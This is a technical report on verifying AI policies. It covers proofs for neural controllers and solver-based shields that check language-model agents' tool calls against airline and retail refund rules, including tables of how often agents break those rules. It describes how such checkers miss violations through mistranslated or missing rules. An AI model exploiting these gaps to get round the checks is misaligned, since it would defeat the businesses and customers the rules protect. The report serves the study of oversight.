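*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to such cases. Its program decides whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit. This limit covers a whole run, unlike XPOMCP's risk limit. Running the program with different limits can give upper and lower bounds on the probability. In the paper's experiments, the bounds were tight enough to be informative, while general-purpose probabilistic model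 checkers were ineffective on the same problems.

### Verifying a simpler policy in place of the network

Engineers can also train a simpler policy to imitate the network and verify that policy instead. A decision tree is a good candidate. It chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is more than 3 units to the left. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 endpoints, so it divides all inputs into 16 regions, while a network with 31 ReLU neurons could have up to 2³¹ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

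*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains such trees with a method called VIPER. The current tree plays the game, and the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken. VIPER then trains a new tree on all the labelled states, giving more weight to states where the wrong action would do more harm. This keeps the trees small because nodes aren't used up on decisions that hardly matter. VIPER achieved a perfect score on the Atari game Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, while an older method that weights all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

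To prove that a tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues used a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. A network averaged the maximum score over 50 test games, and so did a 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. The researchers then used Z3 to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from the new position, so the tree never loses.

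Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The team fixed this in two ways, either by adding one node to the tree so that it chose a safer action in that situation, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

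The proof assumes no friction, perfect bounces and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. These assumptions are easy to accept for a game programmed that way. Bastani and colleagues could not repeat the proof for the real Atari game because they had no model of how it works.

Their proof for cart-pole, where a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, is weaker. The intended property is that the pole never falls, but Z3 checked only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. The controller's perfect average score of 200 suggests that runs last about 200 steps, so the proof covers a small part of each run.

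The counterexample in Pong didn't affect the original network, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether others did. A property proved for the tree also may not hold for the network. Engineers can avoid this problem by deploying VIPER's tree instead of the network, though this can reduce performance somewhat on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

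The simpler policy can also be a short program, as in work by Zhu and colleagues (2019). *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes a version that uses a linear policy. A verifier looks for starting states from which the linear policy reaches an unsafe state. If it finds any, an optimiser adjusts the policy to earn more reward from those states, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none.

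For the invented robot, one might start with the program "drive forward if d > v, otherwise brake". From rest at 0.9, this makes the same eight decisions as the network and crashes too. A better program is

drive forward if d > 1.6v + 0.04, otherwise brake

and it never crashes from any starting distance, as long as the robot starts at rest. To see why, write the speed as n/10. Driving forward once and then braking to a stop takes the robot a distance of 0.02(n + 1)(n + 2). For n up to 5, this is never more than 0.16n + 0.04, which is the distance the program requires before it drives forward. For n of 6 or more, the program would require a distance greater than 1, which is off the scale, so it always brakes. The robot can therefore still stop in time after every decision. On the run from 0.9, the program first departs from the network at the fifth decision, where it brakes and the network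 accelerates.

This example also shows why it is better to adjust the program for reward than for similarity to the network, since closer imitation would have preserved the crash. The 2024 paper contrasts its approach with earlier work that makes the linear policy resemble the neural one, and points out that the neural policy may itself be unsafe.

### What current tools check

Most formal tools still check one decision at a time, including all but one of the formal entries in Marzari and colleagues' table from July 2026. The single-decision tools include Marabou, which grew out of an earlier solver called Reluplex, and NeuralSAT, another SMT-based tool. They can prove that a policy follows rules such as "brake when d ≤ 0.2", but the invented robot obeyed that rule at every step and still hit the obstacle.

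The exception verifies a certificate from control theory called a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must fall as the system approaches its goal. Proving this for every state in a region, and that the system can't leave the region, gives a guarantee for the whole run. As with induction, a check on a single step covers all later ones. But someone has to find a suitable function, and the proof depends on how accurately the model describes the system's movement.

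Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes the existing methods hard to compare. They attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling environments, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. The proofs for Aurora, the block-stacking networks and simplified Pong each rely on features of their problem that make this modelling manageable.

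Policies with memory are harder still to check. In a POMDP, a network often summarizes past observations in a list of numbers called its hidden state, which serves roughly as a belief. The solver must then determine whether any possible history leads to a forbidden action. If it can choose any hidden state, it may return one that no history produces. Constraints on a belief are relatively easy to write, since its probabilities must at least sum to 1, but the numbers in a hidden state have no predefined meaning. Marzari and colleagues regard describing the reachable hidden states as an open problem.

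Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are harder to check because their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear. Splitting into cases therefore doesn't reduce them to linear constraints, as it does for ReLU networks. Their inputs can also be histories of any length, which makes even the set X hard to write down.

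## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents against written rules

A customer-service agent built on a language model reads a customer's messages and decides whether to reply or to call a tool, a function that looks something up or changes a record. The agent's specification is usually a document in ordinary English, such as an airline's refund rules, which the developer includes in the model's instructions. Papers on these agents call that document "the policy", but this report still uses "policy" for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. A solver cannot feasibly check such a model on every possible input, but a program can check each tool call just before it runs, as a shield does.

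The tools often don't enforce the rules themselves. In the standard tests, τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, a second language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a written rulebook. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in these tests carry out any well-formed call, including one that the rules forbid.

### From a refund rule to a solver's answer

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, built a fairly direct version of the check:

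1. A language model, guided by a person, translates the document into typed variables and formulas in SMT-LIB, and an expert reviews the result.
2. For each tool, the expert lists the variables that need values and names the one that stands for permission to make the call.
3. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts those values from the conversation and the call's arguments.
4. The solver Z3 checks whether the rules, the extracted facts and the permission can all be true together. If they can, the call runs.
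5. If they can't, the program blocks the call and sends the agent a smallest set of conflicting statements. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

Take an invented rule: "Customers can cancel for a full refund within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancels the flight." A customer who booked 30 hours ago asks for a refund on a flight that is still going ahead, and the agent proposes to pay it. The query is:

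```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const hoursSinceBooking Real)
(declare-const airlineCancelled Bool)
(declare-const refundAllowed Bool)
(assert (! (= refundAllowed
              (or (<= hoursSinceBooking 24) airlineCancelled))
           :named refundRule))
(assert (! (= hoursSinceBooking 30) :named bookingTime))
(assert (! (not airlineCancelled) :named flightStatus))
(assert (! refundAllowed :named proposedCall))
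(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The rule makes refundAllowed false and the last assertion requires it to be true, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". The conflicting set contains all four named statements, since removing any one would make the rest satisfiable. This set gives the agent the rule that blocked the refund and the facts responsible.

Now suppose the translator wrote "if the booking is at most 24 hours old or the airline cancelled, then the refund is allowed", with => in place of =. This formula requires refundAllowed to be true when the condition holds, but the airline also needed it to be false otherwise. At 30 hours with no airline cancellation, the condition is false, so the formula allows either value of refundAllowed. The solver sets it to true, and the refund goes through. This version can't block any refund, because setting refundAllowed to true always satisfies it. Winston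 and colleagues found this error in a machine translation of the benchmark's cancellation rule.

Z3's result is correct in both cases. Z3 checks only the formulas and values it receives, whereas the airline cares about its written rules and what actually happened to the customer. If a rule is mistranslated or a fact is wrong, the decision can be wrong even though the proof is correct.

### Missing facts

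Leaving out a fact has a similar effect. If the flightStatus line is missing from the query above, the solver can set the flight's status to cancelled by the airline, so it reports "satisfiable". The list of required variables for each tool should prevent this if the program requires a value for every one.

A stricter check would test whether the rules and facts *force* the refund to be allowed. The program would replace the last assertion with (not refundAllowed) and approve the call only if the result is unsatisfiable. If the flight's status is missing, the assertions can now be satisfied by a flight that is going ahead, so the program withholds the refund. The mistranslated "whenever" rule also no longer causes a wrong decision at 30 hours.

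The stricter check would block every refund if the rulebook only listed prohibitions, such as "no refunds on used tickets", because the rules would never imply that a refund is allowed.

Amazon's commercial product, Automated Reasoning checks, applies the stricter check to a chatbot's answers rather than its tool calls. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the product splits an answer into premises (the customer's situation) and a conclusion (the claim about the rules). It marks the answer as valid only if the conclusion follows. If the conclusion could be either true or false, the product returns one example where it is true and one where it is false, which can help the chatbot identify what information is missing.

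### Mistranslated rules

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the 1,242-word document of airline rules in τ²-bench. When they asked a language model for SMT-LIB, the output had syntax errors and undefined symbols. Feeding Z3's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the resulting 50 to 60 lines left out many essential rules. Amazon's tool produced about 600 lines, which a language-model judge rated as covering around 95% of the document, but many of the rules were too loose. The final version needed custom instructions and manual corrections.

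They found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and fixing what went wrong. That is a sensible way to debug a specification, but it means they tuned the rules on the same tasks they later used for evaluation.

Hand-written rules can also contain errors. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. It uses Z3 to check the order and arguments of tool calls. One rule in the retail version of τ-bench requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formula accepts a payment method if it matches the one on record or if its name contains "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula accepts any gift card, even one that isn't in the customer's account. The refund tool may still reject such a card.

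Another of their printed rules, by contrast, is too strict. The document lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode. The printed formula for looking up an order accepts only email, so on its own it would block a legitimate customer who gave a name and postcode.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted how often such defects occur. Their company's program, also called NOMOS, uses a language model to extract rules from a document and then checks the rules without a solver. By their own count, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer named real tools but couldn't work as written. The retailer's rule "authenticate the user first" blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. One airline rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight.

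A rule can also run without errors and still be wrong. In a telecoms rulebook, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The program turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should request it. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs the agent had completed successfully.

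#### Checking the translation itself

Solvers can help here by comparing two translations of the same text. Amazon's product has three language models translate each answer and uses a solver to test whether the translations agree in meaning. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a program that builds two formal versions of the same material and has Z3 search for a sequence of tool calls on which they conflict.

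When two translations disagree, something always needs attention. Agreement is weaker evidence because both translations can contain the same misreading. If both had turned the 24-hour rule into a "whenever" rule, the solver would have found them equivalent.

*VeriGuard* (2025) and *interwhen* (2026) describe systems that go further by generating checking code and a formal specification, then proving that the code meets the specification. The proof rules out bugs in the code, but it still succeeds if the language model misread a refund rule when it wrote the specification.

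For *LEANGUARD* (2026), people reviewed and corrected 45 machine-drafted rules for three τ²-bench domains. Two of the final rules are stricter than the original documents, and the evaluation counts the calls they block separately. This is good practice because otherwise the extra strictness would look like better enforcement.

### Wrong facts

The safest source for a fact is the company's own database. Agent-C can look up the payment method on an order directly, so a language model doesn't have to extract it from the conversation. Yu and colleagues take facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignore the agent's own statements. Winston and colleagues have a language model read the whole conversation, which is more flexible but creates more chances of getting a date or a ticket type wrong.

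Some facts exist only in the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval. Presumably the agent calls this tool. If so, the solver confirms that the agent recorded an approval, but the language model still decides whether the customer gave one.

The facts a checker uses can be wrong even when no language model produced them. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that a labelling program for τ-bench logs matched tool calls to their results by ID number. Most runs reuse the same IDs, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. A checker using these records could conclude that a cancellation had failed when it had succeeded.

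### Vague rules and contradictory rules

Some instructions have no obvious formula. *PROBE* (2026) describes a flight-booking test with 20 rules, of which 16 translate into fixed checks on items such as arguments and database records. The other four needed a language-model judge during training. They include suggesting a round trip and getting explicit confirmation, where it is hard to decide whether a particular sentence counts as a suggestion or a confirmation.

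Other rules can reasonably be written as several different formulas. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 66.3% of an unchecked agent's changes to airline records broke the rules, but the figure fell to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause about confirmation. The agent's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the reading of this one clause accounts for almost half of the apparent violations. Ambiguity also affects the tests of translation programs. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a program that translates English into temporal logic, removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

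A solver can't choose the right reading, but it is good at finding rules that conflict. An and colleagues give an example from Ryanair's refund rules. The document begins by denying refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later it lists exceptions. The translation turned these into two separate rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
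- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

A check of the rulebook alone would find no contradiction, because the rules conflict only for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. This is the normal way to be denied boarding. When the researchers tested an answer about such a passenger, the product reported the situation as impossible and returned both rules. Someone then has to add the exception to the first rule.

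The product tests for this kind of conflict before it checks the conclusion. Contradictory statements imply everything, so a checker that skipped this test could prove both that the passenger gets a refund and that she doesn't. In Winston and colleagues' version, the same conflict would block the refund, and no revision of the agent's plan could satisfy both rules.

### Measured results

Few studies have measured how well solver checks work on tool calls. Winston and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. About half of the agent's changes to records were invalid without a solver-based checker, and 29% were invalid with it. They probably compared the changes with those the benchmark expected, so some of the 29% may follow the rules but still be wrong for the customer. The agent also made fewer correct changes with the checker, which suggests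 that the checker blocked some legitimate changes or made the agent less likely to try again.

Overall task success was similar with and without the checker, but the checker made the agent more consistent. As the number of attempts at a task rose from one to four, the chance of succeeding on all of them fell by 26% with the checker and 40% without it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench:

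| Agent model | Tasks | Runs that obeyed the rules, unchecked | Success, unchecked | Success, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Every run with Agent-C obeyed the rules, as expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any call the program lets through satisfies its formal rules. They probably scored the runs with those same rules. If so, the 100% score confirms that the program works, but not that the written rules were translated correctly into formal ones, and a refund to a gift card that the customer doesn't own would count as compliant.

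The success figures are more informative, but they favour the checker. A run counts as successful only if it completes the task and obeys the rules, so an unchecked agent that gives the customer the right outcome but breaks a rule counts as a failure. Even so, the results suggest that the checks don't hinder the agent. The gain is much smaller for the stronger models, between 1.5 and 5 percentage points. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need the checker less.

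In one small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the Agent-C rules from the English document. With Qwen3-8B as the retail agent, compliance and success were the same as with handwritten rules. Winston and colleagues had far more trouble with automatic translation. One likely reason is that they asked for a whole rulebook in SMT-LIB, while Agent-C has a small language with ready-made terms such as "before".

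Yu and colleagues report large reductions in violations without a solver. The counts show what happened to legitimate calls as well:

| Agent and tasks | Violations, unchecked | Violations, checked | Compliant changes, unchecked | Compliant changes, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26B, airline | 234 of 353 | 3 of 116 | 119 | 113 |
| gemma-4-26B, retail | 188 of 611 | 40 of 582 | 423 | 542 |
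| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 359 of 413 | 2 of 28 | 54 | 26 |

In the first two rows, the checker removed most of the violations with little or no loss of compliant changes. In the last row, it also halved the number of compliant changes. Task success still improved there, presumably because in some airline tasks the agent should refuse and change nothing.

Amazon's own researchers produced its figures, which cover answers about written rules. They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, defined as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that never approves anything scores 100%. Out of 1,689 decisions, the product approved 169 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, and failed to approve 962 correct ones. About 6% of its approvals were therefore wrong, and it withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers.

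An and colleagues reasonably defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than passing a question to a person. But AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives a very different impression. It advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", while the paper reports 42.4% accuracy. The advertised number may come from a different test, or it may measure what the paper calls soundness.

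No one reviewed the rules in that test. For the Ryanair document, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers that the product approved from 25% to 45.5%, and cut wrong approvals from two to none. Only 18 answers in the test should have been rejected, so a true error rate of 15% could still have produced no wrong approvals. Also, about two thirds of the test cases were not held out from the review.

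### When a solver is needed, and whether rules can be soft

Once every variable in the refund rule has a value, one line of ordinary code can check it. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) presents a system that compiles documents into such guard code for each tool. Yu and colleagues also argue that finding the structural defects they observed doesn't require a solver.

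Their own example shows a limit of this approach, because two rules can each pass their checks and still cause a deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Finding such combinations requires reasoning about several rules at once, which solvers are designed to do. Solvers are also useful for comparing translations, handling missing facts and checking sequences of calls. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that uses temporal logic for the order of calls and SMT for their arguments. *Soteria* (2026) presents one that uses the automated verifier Dafny to check an agent's whole plan against the rules before any of it runs.

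Winston and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues and Amazon all treat every rule as hard. *ShieldAgent* (2025) comes closest to using soft rules. In it, a program checks each relevant rule and then makes its final decision by probabilistic inference. Weights would suit instructions such as "suggest a round trip", which an agent should usually follow but can sometimes ignore. They would help less with the Ryanair conflict. If the two rules had equal weights, MAX-SMT would give the same penalty for breaking either, and the passenger's refund would depend on which one the solver happened to break.

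## How solving time grows with traces, rules and networks

A query about one refund contains only a handful of statements, so solving it takes little work. Fitting a rule to a trace involves thousands of soft constraints, and checking a neural network can involve more cases than any computer could go through one by one. Whether the solver finishes depends on how many of those cases it can skip.

### SAT search with an arithmetic check

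Z3 and most other SMT solvers use a design called DPLL(T). DPLL is a search procedure for true-or-false formulas, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. T stands for the theory, which here is linear real arithmetic.

The solver first replaces every arithmetic comparison with a label that can be true or false. In the toy trace with eight Tiger steps, only three different comparisons occur:

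A: x ≤ 0.50

B: x ≤ 0.85

C: x ≤ 0.97

The SAT part of the solver then works on the labels alone. It picks a value for one label, derives any values the clauses now force, and picks again. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks.

Nothing in the labels shows that A, B and C are about the same number, so the SAT part may make A true and B false. The arithmetic part then checks this choice, typically with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. Since x can't be at most 0.50 and also above 0.85, it returns a new clause:

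(not A) or B

This clause rules out the combination for the rest of the search, and it would still eliminate a quarter of all combinations in a formula with 50 other labels. A similar clause links B and C. Three labels have eight combinations, and the two clauses leave the four that correspond to actual ranges of x.

The arithmetic part can also prevent some wrong guesses by the SAT part. In an example from Mazzi, once the search sets x > y to true, the arithmetic part can deduce that y > x is false.

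### Finding the smallest penalty

DPLL(T) by itself decides only whether all the constraints can hold together. One way to turn it into a MAX-SMT solver is core-guided search. A core is a set of soft constraints that can't all hold, and the search uses cores to raise its estimate of the penalty from zero. On the toy trace it could go like this:

1. Require all eight soft constraints. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" with a core: the opening at 0.50 and one of the listens at 0.85. They need A to be true and B to be false, which the arithmetic forbids. Every threshold therefore breaks at least one constraint.
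2. Allow one of these two constraints to break, and solve again. The new core is the opening at 0.85 and the other listen at 0.85. The penalty is now at least 2.
3. Allow one of these to break as well. The formula is now satisfiable, for example with x = 0.9, which breaks only the openings at 0.50 and 0.85.

The penalty can't be below 2, and this solution has a penalty of 2, so it is optimal. The solver didn't need to check any threshold with a penalty of 3 or 4.

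When every constraint has a weight of 1, each core raises the bound by 1, so the velocity-regulation trace in which 33 steps break the fitted rule would take 33 cores. The badly misconfigured Tiger planner, with 1,058 such steps, would take 1,058. Other things being equal, a policy that mostly follows the template should be quicker to fit than one that often breaks it.

Z3's default method for soft constraints is core-guided. Z3 uses its arithmetic solver for real-valued objectives, such as XPOMCP's preference for thresholds near recorded beliefs. OptiMathSAT can also work in the opposite direction, finding any solution and then repeatedly requiring a lower penalty until no solution is left. On the toy trace, it might start with x = 0.4, which breaks four constraints, then find 0.7, which breaks three, and 0.9, which breaks two. No value breaks fewer than two, so 0.9 is optimal.

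An engineer who stops this downward search early still has a usable rule, though perhaps not the best one. Plain core-guided search gives only a lower bound until it finishes, but it starts close to the answer when few constraints break, as with 33 out of 3,500.

### Why a few thresholds keep the problem small

MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so a method that solved every MAX-SMT problem quickly would also solve every SAT problem quickly, and nobody has found such a method. Even problems written in the template language can be this hard, because the "where" clause can express any SAT formula. To write one, give each true-or-false variable its own threshold and let x₁ ≥ 0.5 stand for "variable 1 is true".

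Real templates have only a few thresholds, though, and this changes the problem completely. Suppose a trace has n steps, and each comparison sets a threshold against a number known from one step. Those n numbers divide the possible values of a threshold into at most n + 1 ranges. Moving the threshold within a range changes no comparison, so it can't change the number of broken clauses. With k thresholds, the solver has to distinguish at most

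(n + 1)^k

combinations of ranges. For the 3,500 steps of velocity regulation:

| Thresholds | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,501 |
| 2 | about 12 million |
| 4 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

The dummy literals do not increase this count. Mazzi and colleagues attribute the short running times partly to the small number of thresholds and partly to the number of dummy literals, which grows only linearly with the trace. Linear growth is a weak explanation on its own, because 3,500 literals have 2³⁵⁰⁰ combinations. But the thresholds determine which literals have to be true, so with two thresholds, at most 12 million of those combinations could be the best one.

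A short program could try 12 million combinations in seconds without an SMT solver. With four thresholds, a program that tried a billion combinations per second would need about 42 hours. XPOMCP fitted a four-threshold template to this trace in 70 seconds, so Z3 must skip nearly all the combinations.

The formula gives an upper limit, which the structure of a template often lowers a great deal. In Tiger, the listening and opening thresholds never occur in the same rule and no hard constraint links them, so one could fit them separately and add the numbers of ranges instead of multiplying them. In velocity regulation, the expert's limit of 0.9 on x₁ removes every range below 0.9.

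Each alternative an expert adds to a rule with "or" introduces at least one more threshold, and each new threshold can multiply the count by 3,501. The limit also assumes that each comparison involves only one threshold. If a rule compared a weighted sum of several unknowns with a belief, the boundaries would be slanted planes, and the count would differ but still be polynomial for a fixed number of unknowns.

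### Published running times

Mazzi and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-6700HQ processor and 16 GB of memory. They timed both trace analysis, which fits the rule and finds the unexpected decisions, and shield generation, which fits the rule and prepares it for use at run time.

| Problem | States in a belief | Thresholds to find | Analysing a trace | Generating a shield |
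|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 12.5 s for 2,659 steps | 10–12 s |
| Velocity regulation | 6,561 | 2 | 70.1 s for 3,500 steps | about 50 s |
| Rocksample | 2,048 | 1 | not given | 23 s |
| Battery | 11 | 1 | not given | 3.2 s |

These measurements come from different problems, so they don't show how solving time grows with trace length. That would require timing the same template and planner on increasingly long traces, and neither the 2023 paper nor Mazzi's thesis reports these timings.

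The Tiger experiments come closest to showing how analysis time grows with trace length. A trace with c = 85 has roughly 3,700 steps, and analysing one took 14.3 seconds on average. With c = 40, the trace in the table has 2,659 steps, and the average was 12.8 seconds. So 39% more steps took 12% more time. But the c = 40 traces also have about a thousand violations, and the program has to measure the distance of each violation from 1,000 beliefs, so the comparison probably understates how fitting time grows.

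The number of steps can't explain the differences in solving time between problems. A Tiger trace with 3,700 steps and three action rules produces about 11,000 dummy literals. The velocity trace has one action rule and 3,500 dummy literals, yet its analysis took almost five times as long.

Adding thresholds made no difference either. In the thesis, the velocity template took 70.1 seconds with two thresholds and 69.5 seconds with four, on what appears to be the same trace. This suggests that searching for thresholds does not take up most of the time, since doubling their number should then have had some effect.

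Much of the time probably goes into preparing the formula. Each velocity belief can cover up to 6,561 combinations of difficulties, which the program has to add up to get three probabilities. Over 3,500 steps, it may process as many as 23 million entries, and Mazzi and colleagues wrote this part in Python, which is slow at such loops. Apart from Tiger, which has three rules instead of one kind, the shield times also rise with the number of states in a belief. Timing the preparation and the call to Z3 separately would show whether this explanation is right.

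Another reason battery is fast is that its template applies only when the robot is at a recharge station, and a path of 35 segments with stations 3 to 6 segments apart has only about 5 to 11 stations. Everywhere else the condition is false whatever the threshold, so a step where the robot drives on satisfies its clause automatically and the solver can drop the clause. The same is true of most steps in rocksample, where the robot is usually not on a rock.

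Isolation forest, the anomaly detector in the Tiger comparison, took less than a second per trace. XPOMCP was roughly 20 times slower, but POMCP needed an average of 158 seconds to produce each trace. In velocity regulation, one run took about 10 seconds, so recording 100 runs takes about 17 minutes, while analysing them takes just over a minute. For these problems, recording fewer runs would save more time than using a faster solver.

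### Merging steps that repeat one another

Most steps in a trace add little new information. For example, the first decisions in 1,000 Tiger runs are all made at the same belief. According to Mazzi and colleagues, Z3 detects many such redundant steps by subsumption, which drops a constraint that another already implies. If x > 0.86 is required, x > 0.84 can be dropped.

When identical soft constraints are merged, the new constraint must keep their total weight. If the solver just deleted 999 of 1,000 identical constraints, it would treat a thousand decisions as one, and a rare mistake could outweigh them. Merging also speeds up core-guided search. If 500 listens at a belief become one constraint with a weight of 500, and 400 openings there become one with a weight of 400, a single core containing both raises the bound by 400.

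If a template has only one threshold, an engineer can merge many steps that are not identical. After sorting the steps by belief, the engineer can combine neighbours with the same action into one constraint without changing the lowest penalty. For example, suppose the policy listens at beliefs of 0.846 and 0.848, with no other steps in between. A threshold between the two would violate one step's constraint, but a threshold just above both would violate neither, so the best threshold never has to separate them.

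After this merging, the size of the problem depends on how often the action changes along the sorted list. A planner that always listens below 0.9 and always opens above it produces two constraints, whether the trace has a hundred steps or a million. A planner that alternates between listening and opening around 0.85 produces many. A longer trace is harder to fit only if it adds more of these alternations.

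### Recording more informative steps

Active XPOMCP reduces the data at the source, by steering new runs towards beliefs between its strict and loose rules. In velocity regulation, it stops when the gap between the two rules is below 0.02 for each of the four thresholds. (The thesis prints the loop condition the wrong way round, so that the program would continue while the gap is *small*.)

To compare steered and ordinary runs, Mazzi and colleagues fitted rules to between 5 and 65 runs of velocity regulation and repeated the test with ten random seeds. They measured how well each rule predicted the planner's fast moves:

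| | Steered runs | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed for comparable accuracy | 10 | 60 or more |
| Highest F1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

At 35 decisions per run, ten runs have 350 steps and sixty have 2,100. The active method must refit its rules after every new run. If it starts with five runs and adds one at a time until it has ten, it fits traces of 175, 210, 245, 280, 315 and 350 steps. These total 1,575 steps, still fewer than in one fit to sixty ordinary runs. The saving in planning time is larger, at roughly eight minutes.

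Most of the benefit comes from the third alternative in the template, whose two thresholds depend on beliefs that ordinary runs seldom reach. With 10 to 30 runs, shields built from steered runs gave returns up to 264% higher than those built from ordinary runs. A percentage like this can be large because the return it is measured against is close to zero, as in the earlier shield results.

A fitted rule can have an F1 of 0.79 even when fewer than 1% of steps break it, because F1 ignores slow moves that the rule predicts correctly, and fast moves may be rare. For example, a rule that gets 62 fast moves right and makes 33 mistakes over 3,500 decisions is right 99% of the time, but its F1 is 2 · 62 / (2 · 62 + 33), or 0.79. Mazzi and colleagues attribute the missing accuracy to moves where the rule predicts fast driving and the robot drives more slowly. A shield built from the rule can't correct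 those moves.

In rocksample, which has a single threshold, ordinary runs match steered runs much sooner. Mazzi fitted rules to a planner with 2¹⁵ simulations per move and used them to shield a planner with 2¹³, which is nearly four times faster. The shielded planner earned 4.5% more with rules from steered runs than with rules from ordinary runs after ten runs, 1.7% more after fifteen, and the same after twenty. So steering is worth the effort mainly when a template's thresholds depend on rare beliefs.

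### Case splits in a network

With a trace, the solver has only a few unknown thresholds to find. But when it checks a network on every input, each ReLU neuron adds a case split, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For the 48 neurons of Aurora, the network that controls internet sending rates, that is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard and that the worst-case time of an exact search grows exponentially with network size.

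Many of these combinations never occur, and bounds can rule them out without a search. For the invented robot that should brake whenever d is at most 0.2, the bounds over all speeds were too loose. A tool can then split the range of speeds, which is called branching:

| Speed | Highest score for forward | Lowest score for brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | rule holds |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | rule holds |
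| 0 to 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | undecided |

Two splits settle three quarters of the inputs. The tool can then split the last region again, or try a few inputs there directly and find the violation at d = 0.2 and v = 0.

Splitting input ranges works well for a robot with two inputs. Aurora has 30, so halving each range once would create about a billion regions. Tools for such networks often split neurons instead, computing new bounds for the case where a neuron's input is negative and the case where it is non-negative.

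Tighter bounds on neuron values reduce the number of times the solver must split a neuron into separate cases. Plain bounds give only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, while linear relaxation also records how the output depends on the input. Take a ReLU neuron whose input x lies between −1 and 3. Its true output is 0 when x is negative and x otherwise, so its graph is a line that bends at zero. Linear relaxation allows any output between this bent line and the straight line 0.75(x + 1), which joins its two ends. At x = 0, the relaxed output can be as high as 0.75, while the true output is 0. A proof that succeeds despite these extra outputs also holds for the real network. If the proof fails, splitting the neuron at zero removes the extra outputs, because each half of the bent line is straight.

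Marzari and colleagues list α,β-CROWN among the tools that combine linear relaxation with branching. These tools are sound, meaning their proofs are correct. They are complete, meaning they settle every query given enough time, only if they can keep splitting exhaustively or call an exact linear solver. Marabou and NeuralSAT are sound and complete. Completeness doesn't limit how long a query takes, so any of these tools can run out of time in practice.

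### Longer horizons

Unrolling more decisions makes the formula larger because each decision adds a copy of the network. Amir and colleagues' proof about Aurora with two copies (96 ReLU neurons) took seconds, while the one with five copies (240 neurons) took about 4.5 hours. Each added copy multiplies the number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons by 2⁴⁸, so the total rises from 2⁹⁶ to 2²⁴⁰. The two proofs cover different properties, however, so the longer horizon may not account for the whole increase in time.

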